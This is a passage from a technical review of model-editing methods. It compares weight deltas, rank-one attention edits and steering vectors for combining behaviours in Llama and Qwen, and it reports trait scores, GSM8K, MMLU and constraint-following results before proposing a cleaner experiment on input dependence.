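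The same experiment tested a third kind of edit, which subtracts the weights of a copy trained to avoid a trait from those of a copy trained to show it. With all three of these edits applied together, Llama's GSM8K accuracy was 1.5%. But the hallucination edit alone reduced it to 0.3%, so the collapse can't be attributed to adding the other two.

Perin and colleagues also propose an edit that lies between a weight delta and a steering vector. It takes a steering vector v of length 1 and changes a matrix W, the output matrix of an attention layer, by a multiple of

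ΔW = vqᵀ

For an input x, the edit adds (q·x)v. The vector q is a weighted sum of W's input directions, with signs chosen so that q·μ is never negative for the mean input μ. On the mean input, the edit therefore pushes along v, or against it if the coefficient is negative. On a single input, the size of the push depends on q·x, and its direction reverses if q·x is negative.

Three of these edits together brought all three trait scores below 2 in both models. GSM8K accuracy was 79.2% in Llama and 69.6% in Qwen. If the edits share the same μ, they also share q, so they cannot act on separate inputs, though in practice each trait had its own estimate of μ. Their success suggests that edits don't need to be separated by input when the user wants all of them to act on the same prompts.

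The edit for one trait also lowers the scores for others. The hallucination edit alone lowered Llama's evil score from 95.4 to 26.2 and its sycophancy score from 92.1 to 50.6. A test of interference should include some behaviours whose edits don't reinforce each other.

### Constraints that a program can check

The widest gap between the two operations appears in *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues, 2026). Qwen3 8B was asked for answers that combined constraints on language, length, capitalisation and number of sentences, and an answer counted only if it met every constraint in its combination. The table gives results for 11 of the 15 constraints, which were also used to train the paper's own method.

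| Method | Pairs (%) | Triples (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | 90.7 | 83.7 |
| LoRA adapters merged with DARE | 81.5 | 58.4 |
| Contrastive activation addition | 1.6 | 0.6 |

The steering result is not evidence about interference. Radevski and colleagues point out that such vectors, even when used alone, do much worse than instructions on constraints of this kind. The few steered answers that met all the constraints scored only 1.1 out of 5 for quality, so this broken text probably met them by chance.

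The merged adapters may interfere with each other somewhat. If each adapter met its own constraint independently and with the same probability, the 81.5% success rate for pairs would put that probability at √0.815, or about 0.90. Triples would then succeed about 74% of the time, but they succeeded only 58.4% of the time. The same calculation for written instructions predicts 86%, close to the actual 83.7%. Adding a third adapter therefore seems to lower the success rate more than the extra constraint alone would, although the pairs and triples don't contain the constraints in the same proportions.

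Combinations involving the other four constraints were harder for every method. The merged adapters met 44.8% of those pairs and 17.6% of those triples. Part of this drop comes from constraints that are awkward to combine. For example, German capitalises all nouns, which can clash with rules about capital letters.

### An experiment to isolate input dependence

None of these comparisons varies only whether an edit depends on the input. A further test by Perin and colleagues comes closest. It compares their rank-one edit with an ordinary steering vector in layer 16 of Llama over a range of coefficients. One version adds the steering vector at the output of attention, where the rank-one edit acts. The rank-one edit gave a better balance between strengthening a trait and keeping accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

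They conclude that the advantage comes from encoding the edit in the weights. But adding (q·x)v to the same output while the model runs would give an identical result without changing the weights. The edits differ in that one adds a variable amount and the other a constant amount. The test also covers only one edit at a time, as does the comparison of fixed vectors and rank-one adapters by Adila and colleagues.

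A cleaner experiment would train two adapters on a single matrix whose output goes directly into the residual stream. Merging them then adds exactly s₁ΔW₁x + s₂ΔW₂x at that point, so there are no higher-order terms to lose. The experimenter could replace each adapter's contribution with one of three substitutes:

| Version | What each edit adds | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Weight delta | ΔWx | The original effect |
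| Fixed vector | ΔWμ | The loss from ignoring the input |
| Lengthened fixed vector | ΔWμ, scaled to the typical length of ΔWx | Whether the fixed vector was only too short |
| Shuffled shifts | ΔWx computed for a different token | Whether the shift has to match its input |

The last version keeps the variety of lengths and directions that the weight delta produces but no longer matches them to the current token. If it works as well as the original, the variation matters less than its match with the input.

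Each version needs testing under the four conditions used earlier: no edit, each edit alone, and both together. If a fixed vector alone performs much worse than its weight delta, averaging has weakened it. If the two perform equally well alone but the vector loses more in combination, the delta's dependence on the input protects against interference. If both lose the same amount, the problem lies in the later layers or in the behaviours themselves.

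The experiment should also use two kinds of prompts. In the first, the user wants both behaviours at once, such as archaic language in bullet points. In the second, the user wants a different behaviour for each topic, such as archaic language for history questions and bullet points for recipes. Two weight deltas can separate the topics at the site but two fixed vectors cannot, so any advantage of input dependence should be larger on the second kind.

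For adapters in many layers, the two sources of error in first-order steering need separate tests. The experimenter can recompute Jₖ(x) for every token and add it without averaging. Comparing this version with the merged model shows the error from omitting higher-order terms, and comparing it with the fixed vectors shows the error from averaging. Recomputing derivatives at every token would be slow, but using 100 prompts for each combination, as in the experiment on styles, would keep the computation manageable.
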